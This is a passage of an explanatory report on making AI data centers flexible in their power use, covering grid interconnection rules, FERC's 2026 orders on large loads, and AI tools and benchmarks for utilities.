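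EPRI Europe's *DCFlex* describes cuts of 30% to 40% "within seconds", which slightly overstates the speed, since the 40% cut took about a minute. Even 40 seconds would probably be too slow to stop the first drop in frequency after a sudden loss of generation. Batteries and other automatic reserves have to stop that drop, and a data center could then help the grid recover.

During a ten-hour, 10% cut in power, the top-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance, while lower-priority jobs absorbed most of the cut. The cluster also followed a signal, updated every five minutes, that showed how polluting Britain's electricity was. EPRI says this reduced the cluster's emissions by more than 10% during the test.

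The trial affected no paying customers because the operators had first taken the cluster out of production. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius chose jobs typical of commercial work, but nearly all were fine-tuning, which is among the easiest kinds of AI work to delay.

### Sending requests from Virginia to Illinois

Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested shifting live requests from one data center to another. They ran the same language model on two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Over 15 minutes they lowered the power limit on the Ashburn chips to 375 watts each, then held it there for three hours. The program that distributes requests between the sites detected the slowdown in Ashburn and sent more requests to Chicago.

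Users would hardly have noticed the added delay. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn, and it rose briefly in Chicago until more chips came into service. The researchers generated the requests with a testing tool, although the paper's summary describes the test as moving 10% of "live inference traffic".

Chicago's power use rose by only 3.1 kW, about 5% of the cluster's size. PJM also runs the grid in both places, so moving requests from Virginia to Chicago could relieve crowded lines in Virginia but would do little for a shortage across the whole PJM region. The requests would have to go to a data center on another grid to help with that.

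### Five classes of flexibility

A data center that can reduce its demand still has to agree with its utility on what to promise. Irene Danti Lopez, who leads EPRI's work on this, said in EPRI Journal's *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (2026) that utilities tended to ask what the data center could offer, and the data center would respond by asking what the utility needed. Flex MOSAIC is meant to solve this by giving both sides five standard classes of flexibility, which apply whatever technology a site uses.

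The figures below come from slides by Ratnayake and Scott, and the last column from EPRI's *Large Load Classifications* (2026).

| Class | Notice | Length of each cut | Use in a year | Must also meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Critical Peaking | Day ahead | Up to 5 hours | About 1% (88 hours) | – |
| B, Peaking | Day ahead | Up to 5 hours | About 5% or more (438 hours) | A |
| C, Prolonged | Day ahead | 24 hours or more | Under 10% (876 hours) | A and B |
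| D, Fast | At least 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | Over 8% (701 hours) | A and B |
| E, Fully Grid Responsive | At least 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% (2,628 hours) | A to D |

Compared with a Class B site, a Class C site can keep its demand down for longer, and a Class D site can respond faster.

Some of the numbers are unsettled. According to Rahkonen, a Class B site would have to provide at most 5% and a Class D site at most 8%, but EPRI's slides seem to treat both figures as minimums. The difference matters to a data center with a permit to run its generators for exactly 438 hours. For Classes C and E, which specify "24 hours or more", the working group has also discussed periods from 8 hours to 2 days. EPRI expected to publish a final version by October 2026.

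More importantly, the classes don't yet specify how much power a site must cut. Rahkonen reports that the group is still discussing this, though EPRI's online demonstration tool puts a data center in Class A if 20% of its computing is flexible. A utility can therefore learn from the label when a data center will respond and for how long, but not how many megawatts it will cut.

### Classing a 100 MW data center

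Suppose the 100 MW data center from the earlier examples offers to cut its demand by 20 MW. It can do this by slowing training jobs for up to five hours at a time. It also has a battery that can supply 20 MW for two hours, and diesel generators that its permit allows it to run for up to 100 hours a year.

The site can meet Class A by slowing its training jobs for up to 88 hours a year. Slowing them for 438 hours meets Class B and saves 8,760 MWh, or 1% of the electricity the site would use in a year at full power. For Class D, the battery can respond within five minutes and last two hours, and the site can slow its training jobs to meet another call while the battery recharges.

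The site can't meet Class C because neither the training jobs nor the battery can cover a whole day, and the generators would reach their annual limit after about four days. It is therefore a Class D site for 20 MW.

Suppose instead that the building belongs to a landlord whose tenants refuse to slow their jobs. The generators can still cover 88 hours, so the site meets Class A. But they can't cover the 438 hours that Class B requires, and the battery runs out too soon to meet Class B by itself. The site can't be in Class D either, even though its battery is as fast as before, because Class D includes all the requirements of Class B.

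An owner should work this out before building. Danti Lopez pointed out that a battery affects how much land and which permits a site needs, so adding one later can be expensive or impossible. EPRI is preparing a tool that will calculate a site's class from its equipment and show which additions would raise it.

### From 130 kW to a gigawatt

A 100 MW data center is about 770 times the size of the 130 kW London cluster, and a gigawatt campus is about 7,700 times its size. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius acknowledge that 130 kW "is a pilot" and that larger sites will have to coordinate cooling across thousands of chips, but they expect the same basic method to work.

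Software can probably send commands to many more chips, but cooling is less straightforward. The Phoenix researchers measured the chips' power, not the building's. If cooling takes 30% to 40% of a site's power and stays constant, a 25% cut in the power used for computing reduces the site's total demand by only 15% to 18%. Cooling power should fall too, since slower chips give off less heat, but perhaps not within a minute.

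A bigger difference is that the trials ran many small jobs, so the software could slow the less important ones. A huge campus may spend months training a single model, with all its chips exchanging results. Slowing some chips would hold up the rest, so the operator would have to slow or pause the whole run. That may be technically simpler, but it delays the company's most valuable project.

The next test is at Aurora, the AI data center of nearly 100 MW in Manassas. EPRI Journal reported in July that EPRI planned to run it in late 2026. A successful test would be much stronger evidence than another small trial, particularly if the data center were serving customers at the time.

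If many large data centers cut their demand within a minute of the same signal, the effect could resemble the sudden losses of load in Virginia. The cuts would help if a power plant had just failed, but they could do harm if the signal were false. Grid operators would need to stagger the cuts or limit how fast they happen.

### What it costs to leave chips idle

When an AI data center cuts its power use, the electricity it saves is worth much less than the computing it gives up, because AI chips are so expensive. EPRI and Epoch AI estimate that $371 billion would pay for around 10 GW of AI data centers, which works out to about $37 million per megawatt. Spread over five years of constant use, that is roughly $850 per megawatt-hour, compared with $100 for the electricity at 10 cents per kWh.

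Rare cuts can still be worthwhile. For each megawatt a data center gives up, 88 idle hours a year cost about $75,000 in unused equipment. PJM's latest capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day comes to about $119,000 per megawatt a year, so a data center that received the full price would more than recover that cost. At 438 idle hours a year, the cost rises to about $370,000, which the payment would not cover.

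These figures are rough. They leave out the profit a company expects from its chips, which would raise the cost of cuts. They also don't account for buildings lasting longer than five years or for a mild power cap reducing computing by less than it reduces power, both of which would lower the cost. The difference between rare and frequent cuts is large enough to remain after these adjustments. Owners will probably accept Class A much more readily than Class B unless they get something more valuable than a payment, such as an earlier connection to the grid.

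### Tenants, exhaust and proof

Many data centers are colocation sites, where a landlord provides space, power and cooling and tenants run their own computers. The landlord can't slow a tenant's jobs without permission, and the contract often fixes the temperature of the cooling air. Rahkonen says tenants' contracts would have to cover flexibility, including how much warning the tenants get.

Colangelo and colleagues suggest that AI companies could offer lower prices or better access to chips to customers who accept slower service at times. That could work for someone training a model over several weeks, but it is unlikely to appeal to a bank or hospital that needs its software to respond immediately.

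Landlords can avoid the problem by running generators, but this exposes neighbors to exhaust. Diesel engines emit soot and nitrogen oxides, and grids are often short of power on hot, still days when the air is already bad. Rahkonen considers backup generators realistic for Class A in some places, harder to use for Class B, and unrealistic for Classes C and D in many places. The vegetable-oil fuel used in the Dallas trial could reduce the climate impact, but burning it still produces exhaust.

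Utilities also need proof that a promised cut will happen, or they will have to build for full demand anyway. EPRI Journal says that, in addition to the classes, someone must check that a data center can do what its class requires, and grid operators need controls to call on it to cut power.

It is hard to verify that a data center has cut its power use, because a cut is the difference between what the site used and what it would have used otherwise. Suppose a data center normally draws 90 MW and promises to cut 20 MW during a grid emergency. If a large computing job happens to finish that morning and demand falls to 70 MW, the site appears to have kept its promise without doing anything. A contract can avoid this problem by setting a maximum draw during emergencies, such as 70 MW, which the utility can check on its own meter.

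The trials also provide little evidence of whether data centers would keep reducing their power use over the long term. The London trial lasted five days, whereas a Class B site would have to respond for hundreds of hours a year for the length of its contract. Operators may be less cooperative after repeated heat waves than during a demonstration.

### Contracts already in use

Google has gone furthest commercially. In March 2026 it announced that its long-term contracts with five US utilities included 1 GW of demand response, or cutting demand on request (Barnard, *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job*, 2026). Google can delay or move some of its machine-learning work when the grid is strained. It has an advantage over most operators because it owns both the data centers and much of the work they do.

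The contracts show that at least one large company and several utilities take flexible computing seriously. They are weaker evidence that it works at scale because, as Rahkonen notes, Google has not disclosed how long the cuts last, how large they must be at each site, or whether taking part is mandatory.

According to Barnard, Google told the grid operator MISO in February that flexibility is a finite resource, which operators should use sparingly and mainly during or just before emergencies. That position is much closer to Class A than to Class E.

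Other companies are interested but have less information to work with. In June, three months after EPRI launched Flex MOSAIC, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that data centers and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines. In September, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA formed an alliance to promote flexible data centers (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*).

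Some of the larger claims go well beyond the evidence. National Grid says AI data centers could free up more than 2 GW for the British grid when needed, out of the more than 6 GW it expects by 2030. To do that, data centers, including those that serve live requests or rent space to tenants, would have to cut their demand by about a third on average.

Flexibility also becomes less useful as more data centers rely on it. The first few in a region need to cut back only in the worst hours. Each new one uses up spare power in other hours, so all of them have to cut back more often, leaving more chips idle or burning more fuel. The consultancy Evolved Energy Research expects diminishing returns for this reason and says flexibility can't replace new power plants and transmission lines in the long run. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom*,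 make the more modest argument that flexibility can help connect data centers while that construction catches up.

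## How are new data centers connected to the grid, and who sets the rules?

A developer applies to the local utility for a connection, then waits for engineering studies, a contract and any new equipment the studies show is needed. The length of the wait depends mainly on whether the site needs new high-voltage lines. Utilities, grid operators, states and FERC each control part of the process, and they disagree about where their powers end. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones.

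### From application to power

The developer of the 100 MW data center in the earlier examples would first tell the utility where the site is, how much power it will need at its peak, and how soon. Engineers add the load to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line would overload or any voltage would fall too low. They repeat the check with a major line or power plant out of service, because the grid has to keep working when one fails.

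FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the connection process at SPP, the grid operator for part of the central United States. A load of 50 MW or more on a high-voltage line may need up to three studies beyond the usual ones. SPP charges a nonrefundable $10,000 application fee and requires a $100,000 study deposit. It asks for another $200,000 if it has to simulate how the site's electronics behave during very brief disturbances.

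FERC expects these deposits to discourage speculative requests, which seems optimistic. At the earlier estimate of $37 million per megawatt, a 100 MW AI data center costs about $3.7 billion, so the fee and deposits come to less than 0.01% of that. A developer could easily pay them in several places and build in only one.

PJM's process is less direct. PJM has no queue for new loads and relies on the companies that supply customers to report them, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). In September, 12 utilities presented the large loads they wanted PJM to add to its next long-term forecast. PJM then judges how likely the projects are to go ahead.

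If the studies find a problem, the utility or grid operator designs a fix, such as a bigger transformer or a new line many miles long. Work on the shared transmission network is called a network upgrade, and much of the argument over connection rules is about who pays for it. The developer and the utility sign a contract that sets the maximum demand, the schedule for reaching it and the payments. The utility then builds the connection and usually increases the power supply in stages as the data center fills up.

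| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| PJM's studies of new power plants and of transmission service for large loads | About two years, or one under a new proposal |
| Building a data center | Two to three years |
| Adding batteries or expanding a gas plant on PJM's fast track | Under three years after approval |
| Building a new transmission line | Up to ten years |

Some of these steps can overlap, since a developer can start construction during the studies.

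The country also builds far fewer large transmission lines than it used to. Manjuré reported that the country added 1,700 miles of lines at 345 kV or above each year from 2010 to 2014, but only 350 miles a year from 2020 to 2023. Transmission investment rose from about $20 billion to more than $30 billion a year over a decade, but over 90% of it went to refurbishment and incremental reliability work.

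The utility and grid operator can keep setting conditions after the site opens. SPP requires a way to disconnect a large load remotely and normally limits how fast its demand can change to 20 MW a minute. A 100 MW site that cut its demand by 30% in 40 seconds, as in the London trial, would exceed that limit at 45 MW a minute, so it would need SPP's direction.

### Who decides what

A data center's utility or another supplier usually arranges transmission service with the grid operator, then sells the delivered power to the data center. FERC regulates the transmission service, and the state regulates the sale to the data center. *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, explains the powers that FERC claimed in June and those it left to the states.

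| Body | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Utility | Studies and builds the local connection, and signs the contract |
| State | Regulates retail sales, decides which companies may sell power to a data center, and oversees siting and construction |
| Grid operator | Studies and plans the regional network under rules approved by FERC |
| FERC | Regulates interstate transmission service for large loads, the way grid operators study requests for it, and the cost of network upgrades |

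Suppose a data center needs a $50 million network upgrade. FERC's rules determine how much of that cost is paid by the utility serving the data center and how much by other utilities. The state then decides whether the data center's utility collects its share from the data center or from all its customers. Households can end up paying as a result of either decision. In its fact sheet on the June orders, FERC leaves it to the states to prevent cost shifts among retail customers.

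States can also stop projects. By April 2026, lawmakers in South Carolina, Vermont, New York and Minnesota had proposed temporary bans on new data centers or their permits, according to EPRI, but none of the four proposals had become law.

### Using the room the grid already has

The cheapest way to connect sooner is to find a place where the grid already has spare capacity. EPRI's framework for estimating that capacity starts from the fact that it depends on the kind of load.

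The example region with a 10 GW peak has exactly the 11.5 GW of capacity it needs, so it has no headroom for a data center that runs through the peak. But suppose demand exceeds 9.4 GW in only 88 hours a year. A 600 MW data center that shuts down during those hours would never push total demand above 10 GW, so the region has 600 MW of headroom for that kind of load.

Local limits can lower headroom. If the lines into the area where developers want to build can carry only another 400 MW, headroom there is 400 MW, however many power plants the region has. It falls further if the plants can't change their output fast enough to follow the new load.

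Manjuré explains that EPRI's method combines these checks. Planners test whether the region has enough supply, what its generators can do, what its lines can carry and how well the system handles rapid changes within an hour. They repeat the tests for different Flex MOSAIC classes. Planners can use their existing software, which should make the method easier to adopt. But EPRI released the method as a discussion paper and in May was still recruiting people to help refine it. Manjuré's slides give no headroom figure for a real grid.

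Utilities can also add capacity to the grid without building new lines. A line can safely carry more power when wind cools it, so sensors that track the weather let operators raise its limit on many days. Other devices steer power away from heavily loaded lines, and utilities can hang higher-capacity wires on existing towers. These measures help when the lines limit how much power can be delivered, but they don't add generating capacity.

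### How much load fits if it accepts short cuts?

The best-known national estimate comes from Norris and colleagues at Duke University, who published *Rethinking Load Growth* in February 2025. They studied 22 areas that account for about 95% of US peak demand. For each area, they took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and assumed the grid could always serve a load as high as its past summer and winter peaks. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to be cut to keep total demand below those peaks.

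| Share of the new load's yearly energy cut | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial, so they take more hours than complete shutdowns would. Cutting the new load's yearly energy by 0.25% would take about 22 hours of complete shutdown, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours. That is close to the 88 hours a year in Flex MOSAIC's Class A.

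Nationally, 76 GW is a lot of room. Even EPRI's High scenario adds only 69 GW of average data center demand between 2024 and 2030, although peak demand would grow somewhat more.

But developers don't spread data centers evenly across the country. The Duke researchers found that PJM could take on about 18 GW of new load if that load cut its energy use by 0.5%. In the forecast cited in FERC's order, PJM expected data centers to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. PJM later cut its total forecast for 2030 by less than 1 GW.

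The method also leaves out several things that EPRI's framework includes. It omits the limits of individual lines, so a region may appear to have spare capacity but have none where a developer owns land. It assumes the grid can serve its historic peak at any time in the season, but owners often take plants out of service for maintenance in mild months. It also assumes the existing system is adequate, but PJM is already short of capacity.

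Norris and colleagues presented their 76 GW result as a first estimate, and it is best read as an upper limit. Even half that much would be valuable, which is a strong reason to offer flexible connections. However, a utility can't use the estimate to decide whether to approve a particular site.

### Service that can be interrupted

Ordinary transmission service is firm, meaning the grid operator plans the system to deliver the power even when demand peaks. Non-firm service lets a data center connect before the grid can do that, provided that the operator can interrupt its supply.

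FERC approved SPP's version on June 5, 2026. SPP delivers power to a large load when the grid has enough capacity and can cut the supply when it doesn't. The service lasts up to seven years. SPP set that limit to give customers a reason to arrange enough generation and complete the network upgrades for firm service by then.

For most developers, an early connection should be worth much more than the lost hours. A data center that opens three years sooner gains more than 26,000 hours of operation. If SPP interrupts it for 88 hours a year, it loses 264 of them. Even 438 hours a year would take away only 5% of the added time. The larger risk is that the upgrades aren't finished after seven years, or that interruptions become more frequent as other large loads join. A customer with batteries or generators can manage that risk more easily than one that would have to stop its computers.

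Utilities and developers elsewhere are starting to negotiate similar deals, in which developers offer flexibility in return for faster connections, as Trabish reported in June. According to EPRI, an earlier version of Texas's 2025 law on large loads would have required faster connections for some customers that either supplied all their own power or promised ten years of flexibility. Lawmakers dropped that provision before the bill passed.

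PJM proposed a more forceful approach, curtailing large loads that didn't have matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). SPP offers interruptible service to customers who ask for it, whereas PJM would have based curtailment on whether a customer had brought new supply. FERC seems willing to approve rules like SPP's but wary of rules like PJM's.

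### Building power on site

A developer can also build a power plant beside the data center and use it permanently or only until the grid connection is ready. In June 2025, Ohio regulators approved a 200 MW gas plant to supply Meta's data center in New Albany directly. EPRI reported that the developer expected to finish it in about 15 months, much less time than most new transmission lines take.

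Sites with no grid connection typically pay more for power, according to Manjuré, who sees limited opportunities for them. One reason is that they need spare equipment. Suppose a 100 MW data center runs on 20 MW gas engines. Five can carry the load, but one may fail while another is being repaired, so the owner needs seven, or 140 MW in total. The region in the example needs a margin of only 15% because its customers share spare plants.

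A higher electricity price may still be acceptable if it lets a data center open sooner. By the earlier estimate, AI equipment costs about $850 for each megawatt-hour it can use, compared with $100 for the electricity. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the combined cost by only about 11%, while a year's delay would leave expensive chips unused. This makes on-site plants attractive as a temporary measure. Once the grid can serve the site, it is usually cheaper to connect and keep the engines as backup, if the air permit allows.

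Many projects fall between on-site power and an ordinary grid connection. In co-location, a data center connects to a power plant on the plant's side of its link to the grid. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for these projects and to offer three new transmission services. One is a temporary, interruptible service for use while network upgrades are under way. The other two let a customer contract for a limited amount of grid power, one on a firm basis and the other non-firm. For example, a 100 MW data center with 70 MW of dependable generation could contract for 30 MW from the grid, so the grid would not have to be built for the full 100 MW.

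SPP has a faster study process for new power plants that serve only a particular large load and connect no more than two substations away from it. If the plant and data center are close together, most of the power travels over a short stretch of the network, so SPP has less to check.

Whether these deals help other customers depends largely on whether the plant is new. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 MW from Talen Energy's existing Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The contract adds no generation to a region that is already short of it.

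### Which new plants would supply the power?

Natural gas and batteries are the most likely sources of additional capacity before 2030. EPRI's mid-2025 review of projects found that established gas technologies led the announcements of temporary and supplementary power for data centers, while developers were testing fuel cells, hydrogen and other cleaner options on a smaller scale. Entergy is also building three gas plants for Meta in Louisiana.

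The first plants on PJM's fast track for new generation are mostly batteries. Howland (2026), in *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*, reported that PJM expects two Engie storage projects totaling nearly 1.7 GW, and a 455 MW expansion of an LS Power gas plant, by mid-2029. The three projects together equal less than a third of the shortfall in PJM's last auction. Batteries also have to charge from other plants, so they can cover a peak of several hours but can't supply the steady energy a data center uses all year.

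Power from new nuclear plants will probably come later. Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from a fusion plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to open in Virginia in the early 2030s, but nobody has yet run a commercial fusion plant.

### What FERC ordered in June 2026

The federal dispute began in October 2025, when the US Department of Energy asked FERC to consider standard national rules for connecting large loads. The department's proposals included making new loads pay for all the network upgrades they cause. Utility Dive reported that FERC received about 150 comments in November, many of them critical of a bigger role for the agency.

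State regulators objected most strongly. Those in Georgia, Arkansas and North Carolina warned that the rules could override state authority and disrupt procedures that already worked (New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection*). The national association of state regulators also opposed FERC jurisdiction over these connections, as did some of the companies that need them. Meta argued that a detailed standard rule could slow connections by ignoring regional differences, according to Latitude Media's *What’s in FERC’s large load interconnection docket*. But a data center trade group welcomed a more uniform national process.

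FERC chose regional orders instead. On June 18, 2026, it told PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators in California, New England and New York that their tariffs, the rulebooks for transmission service, appeared unjust or unreasonable. Each had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. In its announcement, FERC said the six regions differed too much for a single solution.

The order to PJM covers four main subjects:

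- **Applications and studies.** PJM needs clear procedures for large loads and operating requirements once they connect. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected above 69 kV and not co-located with a power plant.
- **Costs.** PJM must make the cost of network upgrades easier to see and use a standard agreement to recover it.
- **Flexible service.** Customers that can limit their use of the grid should have transmission services that reflect this.
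- **Nearby power plants.** PJM needs rules for studying a power plant that serves a large load close to it.

The cost agreement could matter most to other customers because the money paid under it reduces what the transmission owner collects from them. Van Ness Feldman explains that the agreement must include a minimum payment based on the megawatts of service requested, similar to those in state tariffs.

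A minimum payment is useful because transmission for data centers can cost about as much as the data centers would otherwise contribute. Buckeye Power, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's area, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. If financing and maintaining the lines costs 10% of that investment each year, the annual cost is $120 million per gigawatt of growth. By Blanford's figures, a gigawatt of data center load would contribute $104 million to $136 million a year, depending on how steadily it runs.

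FERC also wants to discourage duplicate requests by requiring developers to show more evidence of readiness at each stage. Rosner (2026), in *Commissioner Rosner’s Remarks on Large Load Show Cause Orders*, urged grid operators to go further and check that a developer controls a site before including its project in a forecast. That would probably deter speculation better than SPP's deposits, since securing land in five places is harder than paying five study fees.

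The orders cover only the six operators, which serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. The areas left out include most of Texas, which has its own rules, and most of the Southeast, where states and utilities have more control. FERC encouraged utilities outside the six regions to propose similar changes but did not require it, according to RMI, a clean energy nonprofit. FERC has kept the national rulemaking open, so it could still act outside those regions (White & Case).

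### Where the orders stand

The June orders started a process in which the grid operators write most of the details. None of the orders changed a tariff by itself, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law (2026), in *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, that this approach would protect FERC for now from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. A serious court challenge is more likely once FERC approves or imposes specific rules.

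By late July, parties had asked FERC to clarify or reconsider the PJM order, and consumer advocates had complained about its treatment of upgrade costs. On August 14, FERC (2026) paused the PJM case for 90 days so that PJM could consult its members. FERC mentioned the requests for rehearing when it ordered the pause but didn't decide them. In the separate case on co-location, FERC granted some requests for rehearing and rejected others in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing* (2026).

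Five grid operators have proposed changes to their tariffs (Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). The proposals made on November 16 differ considerably. PJM proposed rebuilding its study process, while others focused on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

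PJM's plan, called Fast Energization, would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the projected interconnection time from two years to one. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) explains that an early screening round would show developers the likely results before they had to commit money. Stricter requirements would then remove projects that weren't ready. States would see which transmission costs came from data centers and could charge the data centers accordingly.

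Studying new power plants and data centers together makes technical sense. A 500 MW plant and a nearby 500 MW data center may need few new lines, but separate studies could lead to one set of upgrades to carry the plant's power away and another to bring power to the data center.

A single process could become a bottleneck. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's "mega queue" would slow both new generation and customer connections. He directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want faster service. His concern is reasonable, because one withdrawn project can change the results for everyone studied with it. PJM's stricter entry requirements should reduce withdrawals, but the one-year figure is a projection for a process PJM has not yet run.

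PJM asked FERC to allow 60 days for comments and to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Even if FERC approves the plan on schedule, faster studies won't shorten the years needed to build transformers, lines and power plants.

### Limits in Alberta and selection in Ontario

Canadian provinces have considered more direct ways to ration connections. By mid-2025, developers in Alberta had asked to connect 16,229 MW of large loads by 2029, mostly AI data centers. That exceeded the province's highest demand, 12,384 MW. According to EPRI, Alberta's grid operator responded by temporarily limiting new large loads to 1,200 MW through 2027–28, about 7% of the requests. The operator planned to divide that amount among eligible projects while it wrote permanent rules.

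Ontario's utilities had to accept connection requests from any data center, and those requests had reached about 30% of the province's 2024 peak demand. In June 2025, the government introduced a bill that would require data centers to get approval before connecting to the grid, with priority for those that offer the province strategic and economic benefits.

Alberta's limit gives planners certainty quickly, but it can exclude projects that could have connected where the grid has spare capacity, or whose developers would have accepted interruptions. Ontario's approach could direct scarce power to projects with larger public benefits, but it requires officials to judge claims about jobs and investment that developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

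US grid operators would find it hard to copy Ontario. Federal law forbids undue discrimination in transmission service, so an operator that favored one data center because it promised more jobs would invite a legal challenge. PJM instead favors projects that are ready first, which is easier to defend but doesn't ensure that the most useful projects get the power.

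## Can AI help run the power system?

AI already helps utilities forecast demand, check paperwork and inspect equipment, and it could shorten the studies that decide when a data center or power plant can connect to the grid. But most of the large gains companies and governments advertise are still targets. The few gains that have been quantified are small compared with the electricity AI will use.

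### A consortium to build AI for utilities

EPRI launched OPAI in March 2025, more than a year and a half before APEX. At the time, an EPRI spokesperson told Latitude Media that the field was "still very much the Wild West", with many companies building AI tools and little coordination between them. The consortium includes both sellers of AI and likely buyers. By June 2026 it had more than 130 technology providers and more than 120 utilities and energy companies, according to Bolo AI (2026), a software company that had just joined.

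EPRI's *Work Groups* describes three groups of members. One gathers industry data and develops a language model for the power sector. Another catalogs possible uses of AI and sets up protected environments for testing them. The third collects lessons from companies that already use AI. A small group of utility executives advises on strategy.

The specialized model was the consortium's main promise. Jeremy Renshaw, who leads EPRI's AI work, told POWER Magazine that a general model might misunderstand terms such as "islanding" (running part of a grid separately from the rest) or "black start" (restarting a grid after a blackout without outside power). EPRI, NVIDIA and Articul8 had built a first set of models and planned to offer early access soon.

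EPRI does not yet seem to have a finished model for the public. EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* tells readers to "stay tuned" for a model trained on power-sector data and an assistant that searches EPRI's research library before answering. So far the consortium has mainly produced meetings, guidance on preparing data, a library of possible uses and a test of other companies' models.

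Renshaw's argument has also weakened, because general models now handle the industry's vocabulary well. A specialized model would be more useful if it were trained on records missing from general models' training data, such as utilities' maintenance histories, but utilities would have to share them.

### What language models know about the grid

EPRI tested general-purpose models on questions that 94 experts had written and reviewed across 35 subjects. The American Public Power Association puts the number of questions at more than 2,100. The models first answered multiple-choice questions without web search, then with it. In the last stage, they wrote their own short answers, again with web search.

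The scores below come from slides in EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). EPRI ran each model three times and took the median. A hard question counted three times as much as an easy one.

| Model | Released | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with search | Written answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | 87% | 88% | 64% |
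| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

On the hardest written questions, the top models scored between 46% and 71%, according to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025).

Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If each question had four options, a model that could answer 84% of them and guessed the rest would score 88%, so guessing would add about 4 points, but the models lost 21 to 36. A list of options also lets a model recognize an answer that it couldn't have produced, or rule out the wrong ones. Some of the drop may come from the grading, since software scored the answers and may have marked correct ones wrong because of unexpected wording. Even so, the written test is closer to real work, because engineers rarely have a list of answers to choose from.

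All these models are now more than a year old, including GPT-5 (16 months) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14 months). In EPRI's first round of multiple-choice questions, nine models, including o3 from April 2025, scored between 76% and 86%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to the best AI a utility can buy today. EPRI adds newer models to its online benchmark as it tests them, and still reports that written answers are harder than multiple choice.

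The benchmark covered in E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* tests knowledge, but many of the most promising uses of AI on the grid don't depend on a chatbot knowing the right answer.

### Faster grid studies

One such use is checking applications. When PJM reopened its queue for new power plants in April 2026, it planned to use HyperQ, an AI tool developed by Google, to help check them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Google's grid project, Tapestry, was also developing a tool for PJM to read developers' PDFs and verify the data in them, according to Latitude Media. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke Energy have successfully used AI to streamline parts of the interconnection process.

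AI can also set up the engineering simulations. EPRI (2026) demonstrated a prototype assistant called Raphson at a webinar in March. An engineer types a request, and Raphson proposes a scope of work for approval. It then gathers the files, prepares batches of simulations, fixes simple problems in the grid model and drafts a report. Conventional software still calculates the flows on each line, so the assistant is more likely to choose the wrong study than to get the physics wrong.

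Small mistakes add up over a long job. If an assistant gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and nobody checks its work, it will finish only about 60% of jobs without an error. That is a good reason for the engineer to approve the scope before the work begins.

The largest time savings could come from replacing most of the simulations with a "surrogate" model. Engineers run the full simulation many times, then train the surrogate to predict the results from the same inputs. The surrogate can quickly screen a huge number of scenarios, and engineers run the full simulation only for the ones that look dangerous.

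*Surrogate Modeling of Interconnector Flows* (2026) applies this method to electricity trade between countries. The researchers trained models to predict the hourly flow on cross-border lines from demand and renewable generation at each location. Even a prediction close to the correct value can describe a flow that would leave customers without power, so the researchers penalized one of the models during training for physically unrealistic flows.

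Screening can also miss problems. If 1,000 out of a million scenarios would overload a line and the surrogate catches 99% of them, the other ten never reach the full simulation. Planners can lower this risk by setting the surrogate to flag borderline cases, but they then have to run more simulations.

### The Genesis Mission and Texas

The US Department of Energy is funding much more ambitious versions of these tools through the Genesis Mission, which brings its 17 national laboratories together with companies and universities to use AI in research. The program funded 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), but the grid is only one of its more than 20 subjects, which include biotechnology and quantum computing.

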